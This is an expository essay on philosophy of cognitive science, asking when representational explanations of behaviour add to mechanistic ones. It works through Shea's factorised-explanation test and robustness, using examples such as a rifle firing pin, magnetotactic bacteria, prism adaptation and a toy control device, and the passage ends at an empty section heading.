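# When Representational Explanations of Behaviour Add to Mechanistic Ones, and When They Add Nothing

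## What representational and mechanistic explanations are

A representational explanation of behaviour cites what a system's internal states are about and whether those states are correct. A mechanistic explanation, as the term is used here, describes the system's parts, how they interact and what effects they have, without saying what any of them is about. Psychologists and neuroscientists use both, often for the same animal in the same paper. Philosophers disagree about whether a representational explanation adds anything to a complete mechanistic one. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives the fullest argument that it does.

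A monkey sits in front of two buckets that hold different numbers of objects. In earlier sessions its trainers rewarded it for choosing the collection with more objects, and it now reaches for the bucket with more, which is on the left. A physiologist could explain the reach and, with enough detail, leave no gaps. Light from the buckets changes the activity of cells in the monkey's retinas. Those cells change the activity of cells in the brain, including some in the parietal cortex, a region near the top and back of the head, where activity becomes stronger for one bucket than for the other. The difference affects the motor system, muscles contract, and the arm swings left.

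A psychologist would more likely say that the monkey represents how many objects each bucket holds, compares the two quantities and picks the larger. Shea breaks this into steps: the animal picks out the separate objects in one bucket, adds them up, does the same for the other bucket, compares the totals and chooses. These are the same events the physiologist described, since comparing in a brain consists of cells affecting other cells. There is also evidence that the explanation is right to mention quantity. Monkeys stopped responding to number when experimenters used a drug to silence number-sensitive neurons in the parietal cortex, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) report in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*.

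### Vehicles and contents

In the psychologist's version, the parietal activity is a vehicle, the physical state that carries a content. The content is what the activity represents, for instance that the left bucket holds eight objects. Similarly, the letters "barn" are a vehicle whose content is a farm building for an English reader and a child for a Swedish reader. The shape of a vehicle alone therefore doesn't determine its content, which depends on the system that uses the vehicle and, in Shea's view, on that system's surroundings and history.

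A representation's content determines when it is correct. In an earlier article, *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) starts from sentences. A statement is true or false, and a command is fulfilled or not. States inside an animal can have either sort of content. A state with the content "eight objects on the left" is correct if there are eight objects on the left, and one with the content "reach left" succeeds if the arm goes left. If the vehicle for eight occurs when the bucket holds only six objects, the monkey misrepresents the number.

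Misrepresentation is puzzling because psychologists cite correctness to explain what an animal achieves, yet correctness depends on a fact outside the animal that doesn't affect the processing inside it. Once the vehicle for eight is active, it acts on its neighbours in the same way whether the bucket holds eight objects or six.

Proximal causes and effects are at the animal's surface, such as the pattern of light on a monkey's retina or the movement of its arm. Distal ones are further out in the world, such as the objects in a bucket or the monkey's getting hold of them. When psychologists attribute representations to an animal, the contents are mostly distal. They say that the monkey represents the objects, although the light on its retina is causally closer to its neural activity and often correlates more tightly with it.

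### Correlation and structural correspondence

For a pattern of firing to represent objects in a bucket, some relation must connect the two. Shea works with two such relations, correlation and structural correspondence, and calls them exploitable relations because a system can use them to get something done.

Two things correlate when the state of one changes the probability of some state of the other, as smoke from the windows raises the probability of a fire in the house. Information theory offers a way to measure this. Let *s* be the number of objects in the left bucket and *r* the response of the parietal cells. The entropy H(*s*) measures how uncertain an observer is about the number beforehand, and H(*s* | *r*) measures the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the response. The difference between them is the mutual information:

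I(*s*; *r*) = H(*s*) − H(*s* | *r*)

Pohl and colleagues divide this by H(*s*) to get what they call the sensitivity of the response. It is 0 when the response gives no information about the number and 1 when an observer could infer the number from the response without error. Suppose the bucket is equally likely to hold any number from one to eight, so that the uncertainty, H(*s*), is three bits. If the response always narrows the possibilities to two equally likely numbers, it removes two of the three bits, and the sensitivity is two thirds.

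Sensitivity of this kind is good evidence that the neurons have something to do with number, but it isn't enough to show that they represent it. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the objects in the bucket carry as much information about the neurons as the neurons do about the objects, yet nobody thinks that the objects represent the monkey's brain. Correlation is also too common to be enough for representation. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that on a purely correlational notion, a person's heart rate represents excitement and a green leaf represents past sunlight.

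Correlation alone also cannot explain how a representation can be wrong. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. If a brain area responds in the same way to faces and outlets, its activity correlates with the presence of a face or an outlet, so by that standard its response to an outlet is not an error. Calling that response a misrepresentation requires something more, such as the assumption that the area's function is to help the person recognise other people. Baker and colleagues make a related point about glasses with prisms that flip the image entering the eyes. A new wearer reaches left for a cup on the right, even though their visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

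Structural correspondence holds between whole sets of things. On a paper map, the distances between symbols mirror the distances between towns, so a traveller can plan a route by measuring the paper. There seems to be a similar correspondence in the rat hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. It contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. In Shea's account of how rats plan routes, activity in one place cell tends to set off activity in the cells for nearby places, so the links among the cells mirror nearness among the places. Structural correspondences are also easy to find. With enough parts, one can pair almost any structure with almost any other, so a theory of content has to specify which correspondences the animal uses.

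### Success and failure

Representational explanations typically explain successful behaviour by correct representation and failed behaviour by misrepresentation. The monkey gets its reward because it represented the two quantities correctly. A walker stumbles because she misperceived the ground. These explanations can also account for the particular way in which behaviour fails. In one of Shea's examples, a man misses his train because he believes it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is. The content of his mistake explains why he reached the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train left, which could not be explained just by saying that something went wrong in his head.

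Experimenters can produce such errors on purpose. Pohl and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which Robinson and colleagues stimulated place cells for locations that the animals had learned about, including one where they had found a reward. The animals behaved as they would have at those locations, even though they were elsewhere. Their behaviour made more sense given the place for which the stimulated cells normally fire than given where they were.

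Correct representation explains a run of successes much better than it explains a single one, because a monkey that guesses between two buckets will be right about half the time. Behaviour can also fail for reasons other than misrepresentation. Pohl and colleagues imagine a person who looks at a pattern tilted 30 degrees from vertical and reports a tilt of 25. The visual cortex may have represented 25 degrees, or it may have represented 30 and something interfered between there and the report. Recordings from the visual cortex could in principle distinguish these cases, so the hypothesis that the person misrepresented the tilt can turn out to be false.

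### Why psychology and neuroscience adopted the approach

Computers gave researchers working examples of physical processes whose steps fit what their states represent, so inner representations no longer seemed to require anything non-physical, as they might once have done. Shea describes the Moniac, a machine that models the British economy with water. The levels in its tanks represent national income, imports and taxes. Gravity, valves and pipes determine how the water flows, and the engineers arranged the valves and pipes so that the levels change as the corresponding sums of money would. From the "cognitive revolution" of the mid-twentieth century onwards, psychologists applied the same idea to minds. On this view, thinking and perceiving consist of physical states that interact because of their physical properties and are organised so that these interactions are appropriate to what the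 states represent.

Researchers then used the approach to explain how people guide a hand towards an object and how they work out the grammar of a sentence. It was especially attractive for explaining behaviour directed at absent, distant or imaginary things, since nothing in the present input corresponds to them. For example, some place-cell activity looks like a run through parts of a maze that the animal has never visited. The approach also gave researchers questions to test, such as whether infants represent what other people believe or merely track what those people do.

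Neuroscientists now treat representation as a vital part of their explanations, but in surveys they are also quite unsure which findings count as evidence for it. This is partly because the word has several uses. Baker and colleagues distinguish states that merely carry information, states that carry useful information in a form the system could use, and states that the system does use. Only the last kind can explain behaviour, because a signal that an experimenter can decode from a brain may have no effect on what the animal does.

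### Content without a reader, and without consciousness

Written sentences mean what the users of a language take them to mean, and database entries are about customers or rainfall because programmers and clerks treat them that way. Philosophers call content that depends on interpretation in this way derived. If all content were derived, each thought would need a further thought to give it meaning, without end. So if there is content at all, some states must have it without an interpreter.

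In Shea's theory, content arises from facts about what a system does, how it works inside and how its states relate to the world. Explaining content by imagining a reader inside the head who understands the neural activity would only move the problem to the reader's own thoughts. Shea illustrates his account with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the direction and duration of the dance correlate with where the nectar is. The bees that follow the dance don't need to understand it, only to be disposed to fly to the matching place.

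Machines as well as animals can have underived content. Shea counts a designer's purpose as one possible source of a system's functions, so the internal states of a control device can have content too. That content may not be wholly independent of the designer, but the device, unlike a database, works without anyone reading its internal states.

The states at issue also don't have to be conscious or to be beliefs. Someone walking down a busy street adjusts their gait to the people around them, mostly without noticing. The states that track those people are representations in the relevant sense, and Shea calls them subpersonal. Calder and Lee's review of his book defines the term roughly as unconscious states involved in information processing. Conscious thoughts and beliefs are more complicated because people justify them, offer them to one another as reasons and put them into sentences.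 Shea sets these aside and allows that beliefs may need a different theory. So a good account of the monkey's parietal cortex would not automatically be an account of what it is to believe that one bucket is fuller.

### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

Philosophers of science usually define "mechanistic explanation" broadly enough to include explanations that appeal to representational content. On the standard view, which Weiskopf (2011) summarises in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, a mechanistic explanation of a system's capacity describes the system's parts, their activities and how they are organised to produce that capacity. A good model also covers how the mechanism starts and stops, and how it responds to abnormal inputs and internal damage. Because this definition allows for parts that represent, many philosophers count representations among the components of mechanisms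 and treat representational explanation as one kind of mechanistic explanation. Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same framework. Kohar (2023), in *Neural Machines*, uses it to argue for a neuroscience that explains without representation.

Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* traces some disputes about mechanisms to people conflating distinct questions, which is also easy to do on this topic. This report takes for granted that the brain is a mechanism. It compares explanations that include what the mechanism's parts represent with explanations of the same mechanism that leave this content out. "Mechanistic explanation" will refer to the second kind.

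Believers in representation are also committed to the existence of such an account, because they hold that vehicles are physical states that affect one another through their physical properties. As Shea acknowledged in 2013, this means that a complete causal description of the system is available in principle, from stimulation at the senses through every internal change to every bodily movement. Nobody has such a description for a monkey. But if contents were useful only because we lack one, neuroscientists could drop them as the description was filled in. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that content is a gloss, an informal description added to a theory that explains without it, while Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the view that content sometimes belongs to the theory itself. The question between them is what someone with the complete causal description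 would still learn from being told that this activity stands for the number of objects in the left bucket.

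## The test for whether content adds anything

Someone with a complete causal description of the monkey would know what every pattern of firing in its brain does. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks which of those effects, if any, would make a pattern a representation. In what he calls the job description challenge, anyone who calls a state inside a system a representation has to say what the state does there that amounts to representing.

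Ramsey explains the demand with a comparison in his opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*. Suppose a biologist claims that a structure in an organism is a pump but, when asked how it works as a pump, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. Colleagues could fairly reply that the structure is a sponge, because a pump has to move material from one place to another. Ramsey thinks many neuroscientists are in the biologist's position, because they call a state a representation but describe it as doing some other kind of work.

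A theory of content does not meet the challenge by itself. The position of a compass needle depends on the magnetic field, and this dependence determines what the needle's position is about. Someone could understand the dependence fully without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. The compass works as a representation because a person reads it. Nobody reads the states inside a brain, so a theorist has to describe another way that a state's content matters to what the system does with it.

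Ramsey asks whether describing a state as a representation has some explanatory benefit, and he admits that deciding this takes judgement. He sets aside whether a thing can or must be described in representational terms, because both answers are trivial. Anything can be described that way, since one could even credit a rock with the belief that it ought to sit very still. Nothing has to be, since a description in terms of physics is always available.

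### Receptors and relays

Ramsey mainly criticises what he calls the receptor notion of representation. Neuroscientists often say that a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge because edges reliably make it fire. Ramsey objects that such correlations are everywhere. Iron rusts in the presence of water and oxygen, and the immune system reacts to infections, but he sees no reason to call either response a representation. In his view, a state that merely responds to one thing and sets off another is a relay. He argues that if relays counted as representations, the claim that thinking involves representations would become a "remarkably boring thesis" (quoted in Ward 2026, *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*).

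The same problem arises for states that produce behaviour. Ward argues that when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it simply causes a muscle to contract, even though one could say that it commands the muscle to do so. She calls such states triggers.

Ramsey accepts the internal representations in classical computational theories, which explain thinking as the manipulation of symbols. In many of these theories, the symbols form a model of some part of the world, and the system works on the model instead of the thing itself, much as a traveller plans a route on a map. But he argues that most neuroscientists and builders of neural networks describe only relays.

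That conclusion may be too sweeping. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, points out that neuroscientists usually treat an edge detector as one element in the animal's wider model of its surroundings, where its activity stands in for an edge. If that is right, a cell can be a receptor and also do the job that Ramsey accepts in the classical case. Ramsey's objection still holds against anyone whose only evidence that a cell represents edges is that it responds to them.

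### The rifle

Ramsey's clearest example of a relay is the firing pin of a gun. Shea, who takes up the example, divides the firing of a rifle into five steps:

1. The user's finger moves back.
2. The trigger moves back.
3. The firing pin shoots forwards.
4. The charge in the cartridge ignites.
5. The bullet leaves the barrel.

The pin has several features that philosophers have used to define representation. Its movement correlates with the movement of the finger, the designer put it there because of that correlation, and the cartridge responds to it. A theorist could therefore say that the moving pin represents that the finger has moved back and carries the instruction to fire a bullet. This gives a second explanation of the shot, in which the finger moves, the pin comes to represent that the finger has moved, and the bullet flies out. But this explanation only repeats steps 1, 3 and 5,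 with a new name for step 3.

The new name doesn't help anyone predict what the rifle will do. Suppose a twig catches the trigger. On the representational account, the pin misrepresents, because no finger has moved, and the rifle fires anyway. Someone who knew only the five steps would have predicted the shot, since anything that moves the trigger back will move the pin. Or suppose the charge is damp. The representational account says that the pin represents the finger correctly and the cartridge fails to carry out the instruction. A gunsmith learns nothing from this description except that step 3 occurred and step 4 did not.

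### Factorised explanations

Shea turns the example into a general test. He observes that we can in principle split any interaction between a system and its surroundings into three parts. The first is how the world changes the system's inputs, such as the light on a retina or the position of a trigger. The second is how those inputs change the system's inner states and eventually its movements. The third is how the movements change the world. An explanation with these three parts is a factorised explanation. In the rifle, the first part is the finger moving the trigger, the second runs from the trigger to the burning charge, and the third is the flight of the bullet.

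A factorised explanation includes things beyond the system's surface, such as the finger and the bullet, or, in the monkey's case, the buckets and what the animal gets from them. Referring to the outside world therefore doesn't by itself give a representational explanation an advantage.

The test compares the two explanations step by step. If every step in the representational explanation corresponds to a step in the factorised one, and the steps connect in the same way, the two "march exactly in step", as Shea puts it, and content adds nothing. Content adds something if the representational explanation shows a pattern that the factorised one splits into unrelated cases. Shea thinks this happens when many different inputs lead to the same inner state because they all come from the same distal condition.

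Some philosophers want content to explain something that nobody could explain without it. Shea considers that demand too strong. A complete causal account is always available in principle, so content could not meet the demand in any system, including brains. His test requires only that an explanation that mentions content be better than the factorised one.

### Bacteria, roots and seedlings

The rifle is an easy case because hardly anyone thinks it contains representations. Magnetotactic bacteria are harder, since they are alive and natural selection has shaped their behaviour. They live in water and sediment and contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals called magnetosomes. Blakemore, the microbiologist who explained their magnetic sensitivity in 1975, saw them as "swimming compass needles", according to *Escape motility of multicellular magnetotactic prokaryotes*. The Earth's magnetic field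 turns the cell, and the cell swims in the direction it points. Away from the equator the field lines slope, so a cell that follows them the right way goes down, away from surface water with too much oxygen.

The philosopher Fred Dretske made these bacteria a standard example in 1986, and some theories of content imply that the magnetosome represents the direction of oxygen-free water. In the factorised explanation, the field causes the alignment and the alignment causes the direction of travel. The representational explanation has the same steps in the same order. If someone holds a strong magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up towards the oxygen. The causal account already implies that the cell will follow the strongest field, whether or not we call this misrepresentation. Dead bacteria also line up with a magnetic field, as a small magnet in water would, so the alignment doesn't require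 the cell to process anything.

Selection alone is thus not enough for content to pass the test. The magnetosome has a biological function because swimming along the magnetic field helped the bacterium's ancestors survive. This function helps explain why the crystals are there, but adding that they represent oxygen-free water explains nothing more about where the cell goes.

Real magnetotactic bacteria are more complicated than the ones in the philosophers' example. In *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026) put one species into thin glass tubes with more oxygen at one end, and the cells gathered in a band where oxygen was low. A mutant strain with no magnetosomes formed bands that differed only slightly, so sensing oxygen was enough under these conditions. The magnetic field mattered mostly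 when it pointed the wrong way for the cells' preferred swimming direction, which made the densest part of the band 70 to 75 per cent less intense. The cells also responded to light. In earlier work on the same species, cells that had been swimming towards one magnetic pole without oxygen swam to the other as soon as they were exposed to oxygen.

The magnetosome still responds only to the field, so these findings don't support treating it as a representation. But they do mean that the behaviour of dead cells can't show whether the whole bacterium has representations. That would depend on whether some state inside it combines oxygen, light and perhaps other cues to keep track of a condition beyond its surface, which the tube experiments don't establish.

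Plants provide simpler cases. Roots grow towards water by following differences in concentration in the soil that touches them. To explain why this behaviour evolved, a biologist needs to mention only the water available at the root, so there is no distal fact for the root to represent. A germinating seed does have a distal fact it might represent, the direction of the sun, because it benefits from reaching the sunlight above the soil. It finds the way up by responding to gravity. If gravity is its only cue, "it grows towards where it represents the sun to be" predicts the same growth as "it grows against gravity", and the second description also covers a seed planted in a pot lit from below.

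### The trouble with finding content everywhere

A theory of content is too liberal if it assigns content to firing pins, magnetosomes and seedlings. Ramsey describes one problem with such a theory. If a scientist proposed a purely mechanical theory of memory, in which certain inputs put parts of the brain into certain states, the liberal theory would count those states as representations simply because they respond to those inputs. Almost no theory of the mind could then avoid being representational, and the claim that brains use representations would no longer be a discovery that could have turned out false. A second problem is that a scientist would learn very little about a system from hearing that it had representations, because firing pins and seedlings would have them too.

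In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga (2016) defends the liberal view that many states in simple organisms are real representations. He uses a version of teleosemantics, which bases content on biological function. On this version, a state is a representation if one mechanism has the function of producing it under some condition and another has the function of responding to it. Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla object that the functions of such states and what they are sensitive to explain them completely, so attributing content adds nothing and the states are not representations.

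Artiga replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. If teleosemantics is true, being a representation consists in having the right functions, so an explanation that cites those functions cites the same facts as one that cites representation, and can't displace it. He adds that a property can be real even if mentioning it isn't always useful. *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* responds that he attacks a different argument from the real explanatory challenge, which his defence leaves unanswered.

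Artiga is right that a state could have content that doesn't help anyone explain behaviour. Shea agrees, and he doesn't think a state's content depends on an observer finding it helpful. But this supports only the claim that the content exists. Even if the firing pin's content were identical to its function, a gunsmith who already knew the function would learn nothing from being told the content. If a system fails Shea's test, content doesn't help explain its behaviour. To conclude that the system has no content at all, one needs the further premise that a good theory should pick out states whose content generally helps explain behaviour. Shea accepts a premise of this kind and builds his theory so that the rifle and the standard bacterium have no content.

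There are other ways to exclude the firing pin. Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, argues that scientists attribute representations only to systems they see as organisms, with goals and mechanisms that produce behaviour serving those goals. This explains why they don't talk about what guns represent, but it helps less with the bacterium, which is easy to see as an organism with goals. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, allows that detectors can be mental representations when they contribute to intelligent behaviour as parts of a larger system with distinctively cognitive processes, such as certain kinds of learning. His condition would exclude the seedling, but only from having mental representations. He takes no position on whether detectors that fail it are representations of some other kind.

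### What content could add

Content could add generality by grouping cases that would otherwise look unrelated. Some generality is too easy to get to count, because a factorised explanation can also use general descriptions. For example, "the trigger moved back" covers both quick and slow pulls, and "the pin moved" covers both steel and brass pins. To add something, content has to group cases that still differ when the system's inputs and inner states are described at a sensible level of detail.

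Content could also support richer inferences. If a psychologist learns that a state represents number, she can expect it to play a part in comparing and adding, and to lead to a particular kind of mistake when it is wrong. This is in tension with generality. A property found in everything from rifles to brains would support few inferences, while a property found in only one monkey would not support any generalisation. Shea wants content to lie between these extremes. On his account it arises only where several features occur together, and do so often enough that finding some is a reason to expect the rest.

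Explanations also differ in the counterfactuals they support, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Artiga gives the example of Barcelona's victory in the 2015 Champions League. One explanation lists every pass, foul and goal. Another is that Barcelona controlled the midfield and attacked well. The list gives more detail about the actual match, but we learn more from the shorter explanation about what would have happened if the match had gone slightly differently. If Luis Suárez had missed his chance, Barcelona were playing so well that they would probably have scored some other way.

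Counterfactuals can also count against content. Some ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. If an ant represented that its nestmate was dead, one might expect it to leave living nestmates alone whatever they smelled of. Artiga describes an experiment in which researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, and the workers carried 90 per cent of the pupae to the pile. The correct explanation of this case refers to the chemicals and not to death. Even if the ants misrepresented the pupae as dead, one would need to know about the chemicals first to predict that mistake.

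### Explaining without causing

Even if content supports generalisations and counterfactuals, it may not explain anything. Vehicles act through their physical properties, so what they represent doesn't seem to help cause behaviour. In Dretske's example, which Rupert repeats, an opera singer's notes may break a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings may have nothing to do with the breaking.

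The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a property can help to explain an effect even if another property causes it. For example, a square wooden peg won't go into a round hole with the same area as the end of the peg, and the natural explanation is that the peg is square. If its sides have length *s*, the radius of the hole is *s*/√π, or about 0.56*s*. The distance from the centre of the peg to a corner is *s*/√2, or about 0.71*s*, so the corners reach about a quarter further out than the rim.

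On any particular attempt, resistance between some bits of wood near the peg's corners and some bits of material around the hole stops the peg. Jackson and Pettit hold that these bits cause the peg to stick and the squareness does not. But an explanation that cites the squareness covers something that a description of the bits would leave out, which is that the peg would still have stuck if the person had turned it, or used another piece of wood, and different bits had met. They call this a program explanation. It gives information about "the range of states that do or would produce the result", while a process explanation identifies the state that actually produced it.

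They introduced the distinction to defend explanations that cite contents which depend on things outside the head, and Shea uses it for the same purpose. When the monkey reaches left, the firing of particular neurons may cause the movement. But the fact that its brain correctly represents that there are more objects on the left could still explain why it gets the fuller bucket across many trials in which the light, the firing and the movement all differ. A program explanation needs this kind of variation. In the rifle, every shot goes through the trigger, so there is no such variation for the pin's supposed content to unify.

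A stricter philosopher might say that explanatory relevance is not enough, and that content should count only if it causes something. The argument that it doesn't is known as causal exclusion. The firing of the neurons is enough to move the arm, so unless the movement has two separate sufficient causes, the content doesn't cause it.

Shea replies that the same reasoning would also rule out neurons as causes. A neuron fires because charged particles move across its membrane, so the particles would exclude the firing as a cause. More basic physical events would then exclude the particles, and so on down to the lowest level of physics, if there is one, where it is debatable whether there are causes at all. Someone who takes exclusion seriously therefore can't treat neurons as the real causes. The alternative is to allow causes at more than one level, on the grounds that a neuron and the particles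 that make it up are not competing causes.

This reply removes a general objection to higher-level causes, but it doesn't show that content is one of them. A firing neuron is in the same place as the particles that make it up, whereas content, on Shea's theory, depends partly on the animal's surroundings and past. Two monkeys trained differently could have exactly the same pattern of firing but with different contents, and their arms would move in the same way. Dretske answered that content helps explain how the brain came to be wired as it is. Shea leaves open whether content is a cause and claims only that it is explanatorily relevant, as the squareness of the peg is.

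## Robustness: one outcome reached in many ways

If content explains behaviour in the way that squareness explains why the peg sticks, the behaviour must have the same result across many different inputs and movements. Shea calls such a result a robust outcome function. An output is a robust outcome function of a system if

1. the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs, and
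2. the system produces it in a range of external conditions that matter to whether it succeeds.

An output can be a bodily movement, an action such as pulling a lever, or a consequence of an action, such as getting food. Shea defines robustness without reference to goals or representations because he wants to use it to explain what representations are good for. He also allows that a system can produce an outcome robustly without representing anything.

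Both clauses depend on how we count inputs and external conditions. Inputs are different only if the system is sensitive to the difference. A mechanism that switches on at 20 °C may also switch on at 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, but Shea treats these as one input, because the mechanism has only generalised from one temperature to its neighbours. If the mechanism also switches on when the light gets stronger, it has two inputs. External conditions count only if they matter to the system, as the wind does to a squirrel on a thin branch but the alignment of the planets does not.

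### A squirrel, a ball and a plant

Shea's example is a squirrel raiding a bird feeder on a pole. It crawls along a thin branch, loses its balance in the wind, recovers, gets past a collar meant to keep squirrels out and reaches the nuts. Its behaviour meets the first clause because it responds to what it sees and feels wherever it is, and the second because it succeeds despite the wind and the collar. If it falls, it sets out again from the ground. Ernst Nagel, whose account of goal-directed behaviour resembles Shea's, distinguished variation in where a system starts from disturbances along the way. Shea treats the two together because a fall often gives the squirrel a new starting point.

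A ball that shakes itself in a rough, shallow crater would reach the bottom from many starting points, so it seems to meet the second clause. But it would shake the same way wherever it was and whatever happened to it. Because it responds to no inputs, it fails the first clause, and Shea thinks its behaviour doesn't call for a representational explanation.

A plant that scatters its seeds in all directions is a less obvious case. Some seeds land in a gap in the forest where light reaches the ground, although the plant does not aim at the gap, just as the ball does not aim at the bottom of the crater. But natural selection will typically have made the plant sensitive to several cues about the season, so that it releases its seeds at a good time. Several inputs therefore lead to the outcome, and the plant succeeds wherever the nearest gap is, which Shea counts as robust.

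Denis Walsh and some other philosophers would require a goal-directed organism to do different things in different circumstances, but this plant has only one way to get its seeds into the light. Shea leaves this requirement out because natural selection often produces strategies that cover all cases with a single kind of behaviour. Oddly, his choice means that a second plant that scattered its seeds just as widely, but timed their release by day length alone, would fail the first clause. It would fail because it used fewer cues, even if its seeds reached the light just as often.

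### Reaching for a target

Shea's main example of robustness is the way people guide their hands. In 1986, Goodale and colleagues asked people to point at a target and sometimes moved it by several degrees while the participants' eyes were jumping. The participants didn't notice the change, but their hands changed course and went to the new position.

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, had thirteen participants draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed them the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted this line left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. The participants moved their hands the opposite way, so that the line they saw came out straight. Afterwards they greatly underestimated how far their hands had strayed, and nine of the thirteen got the direction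 wrong.

In a later version of the task, thirty-one people steered a cursor with a joystick while the computer rotated the cursor's path on 79 per cent of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, report that the participants noticed about two thirds of these rotations, but brought the cursor to the target whether they noticed or not. They weren't completely unaware of the rotations they missed. The further the cursor had strayed, the less confident they were when they said that nothing had happened. But they could correct for a rotation without being able to report it, which fits Shea's view that the states guiding the hand are subpersonal.

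These corrections take place within a single movement. A slower process keeps reaching accurate over many movements, and researchers study it with prism glasses that shift the scene to one side. Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea (2018), in *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation*, describe the usual pattern. A person whose glasses shift everything 10 degrees to the right at first points too far to the right, but with practice hits the target again. When they take the glasses off, they point too far to the left, because their movements still partly compensate for the shift.

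The after-effect is smaller than the shift. In one experiment in *On the Mechanics of Immediate Corrections and Aftereffects in Prism Adaptation* (Pochopien, Spang and colleagues, 2017), prisms shifted the scene by 14.2 degrees. With the lights on, people's first attempts missed by about 10 degrees, a little over 70 per cent of the shift. The researchers attribute the difference to people turning their heads without realising it. When the participants took the glasses off after practice, they missed by about 5 degrees in the other direction.

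This after-effect suggests that practice changed more than where people chose to aim. In a common analogy that Petitet and colleagues repeat, a marksman whose telescopic sight is out of line can either aim to one side of the target or realign the sight. If people wearing prisms only aimed to one side, they could stop as soon as the glasses came off. The slower process also seems separate from correcting a movement in progress. Shea notes that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, still correct their reaches on the way to the target but don't adapt to prisms.

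Adaptation also makes it harder to describe reaching in terms of inputs and movements alone. The same pattern of light on the retina leads to one arm movement before practice with the glasses and a different one after. Someone who described only the light and the movements would need a new description after every change of glasses, whereas "the finger goes to the target" describes practised reaches with or without the glasses.

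### A device that compares two numbers

Shea reduces the control of reaching to a toy device that moves along a line. A register inside it, *r*, keeps track of the device's position, *x*. Another internal state, *t*, has a fixed value that corresponds to the place where the device should stop. The device subtracts *r* from *t*, and the difference drives its wheels. Let *t* = 10 and *r* = *x*, and suppose that on each step the device moves by

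0.5(*t* − *r*)

If the device starts at 2, the difference is 8, so it moves 4 units to the right and reaches 6. The difference is now 4, so it moves 2 units and reaches 8. If it starts at 18, the difference is negative, so it moves left. The last column below shows the same device with a fault that makes *r* equal *x* + 1.

| Step | Start at 2 | Start at 18 | Start at 2 with *r* = *x* + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
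| 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 14 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 8.125 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 8.5625 |
| Comes to rest at | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Each step halves the remaining distance, so the working device gets arbitrarily close to 10. If someone pushes it from 9 back to 4, it moves to 7, then 8.5, and so on. Shea counts reaching the target as a robust outcome of such a device because it gets there from different starting points and despite interference. He admits that the robustness is modest.

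The faulty device stops when *r* reaches 10, which now happens at 9. In representational terms, *r* represents the device's position, and when the device is at 9, *r* misrepresents that position as 10. This explains the specific way the device fails. If *r* read three units too high, the device would stop at 7, whichever side it came from.

A different fault would produce the same movements. Suppose *r* is accurate but *t* has slipped from 10 to 9. The device then moves by 0.5(9 − *x*) on each step, which is equal to 0.5(10 − (*x* + 1)). The first fault is an error about where the device is, and the second is an error about where it should go. Someone would have to examine *r* and *t*, not just watch the wheels, to find out which had occurred.

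A mechanic could equally describe the faults as an offset in *r* and a change in *t*, and use the equation to calculate where the device will stop. For such a simple device, describing the faults in terms of content adds little. Diagnosing misrepresentation also assumes that the device is supposed to reach 10, and the equation provides no basis for treating 10 rather than 9 as the target.

### Bridging

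Content adds more to an explanation when many inputs and movements connect the same condition in the world to the same outcome. Suppose a squirrel can find out that a feeder is full by seeing the nuts, smelling them or hearing them rattle, and can reach it along a branch, up the pole, along a fence or by jumping from a roof. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 possible histories from input to movement, each with its own sensory stimulation and sequence of muscle contractions. But all 12 follow one pattern: when the feeder is full, the squirrel gets the nuts. Shea says that a state inside the squirrel bridges across the inputs if it connects with the full feeder through all of them, and bridges across the movements if it connects with getting the nuts through all of them.

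Comparing twelve histories with one pattern makes content look more useful than it is. Suppose all three inputs put the squirrel's brain into the same state, and this state leads to one of the four sequences of movement, depending on where the squirrel is. A description that never mentions content then needs only seven links, three into the state and four out of it. With ten inputs and ten routes, the internal state would reduce a hundred histories to twenty links. Much of the simplification therefore comes from the vehicle, the internal state itself, and doesn't depend on treating that state as a representation.

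The seven links don't show why these three inputs belong together. The sight, the smell and the rattle all come from the full feeder, but inside the squirrel they may have nothing in common except that they cause the same state. Similarly, the four sequences of movement have little in common apart from where they lead. Saying that the state represents that the feeder is full connects the inputs to their source and explains why the movements that follow usually end with food. The factorised explanation contains the same facts but doesn't unify them in this way, although Egan replies that the vehicle can connect the inputs to the movements without its content.

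The unified explanation can also suggest new experiments. If jays gather whenever the feeder is full, someone who thinks the state represents a full feeder has a reason to test whether the squirrel can learn to use the jays as a sign. The list of seven links gives no such reason. If the smell lingers after the nuts have gone, a single misrepresentation also explains wasted journeys along all four routes.

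Shea illustrates bridging across movements with the example of watching a teenager play a game on a phone without being able to see the screen. The thumbs seem to move at random, and the pattern appears only when we see what happens to the character in the game. In an experiment reported in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, participants used very different movements to achieve the same outcome, steering a cursor to a target either with one hand or by tilting their whole body. What the two performances had in common is obvious from a description of the cursor but would be hard to see from a description of the muscles.

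### Number in the monkey's brain

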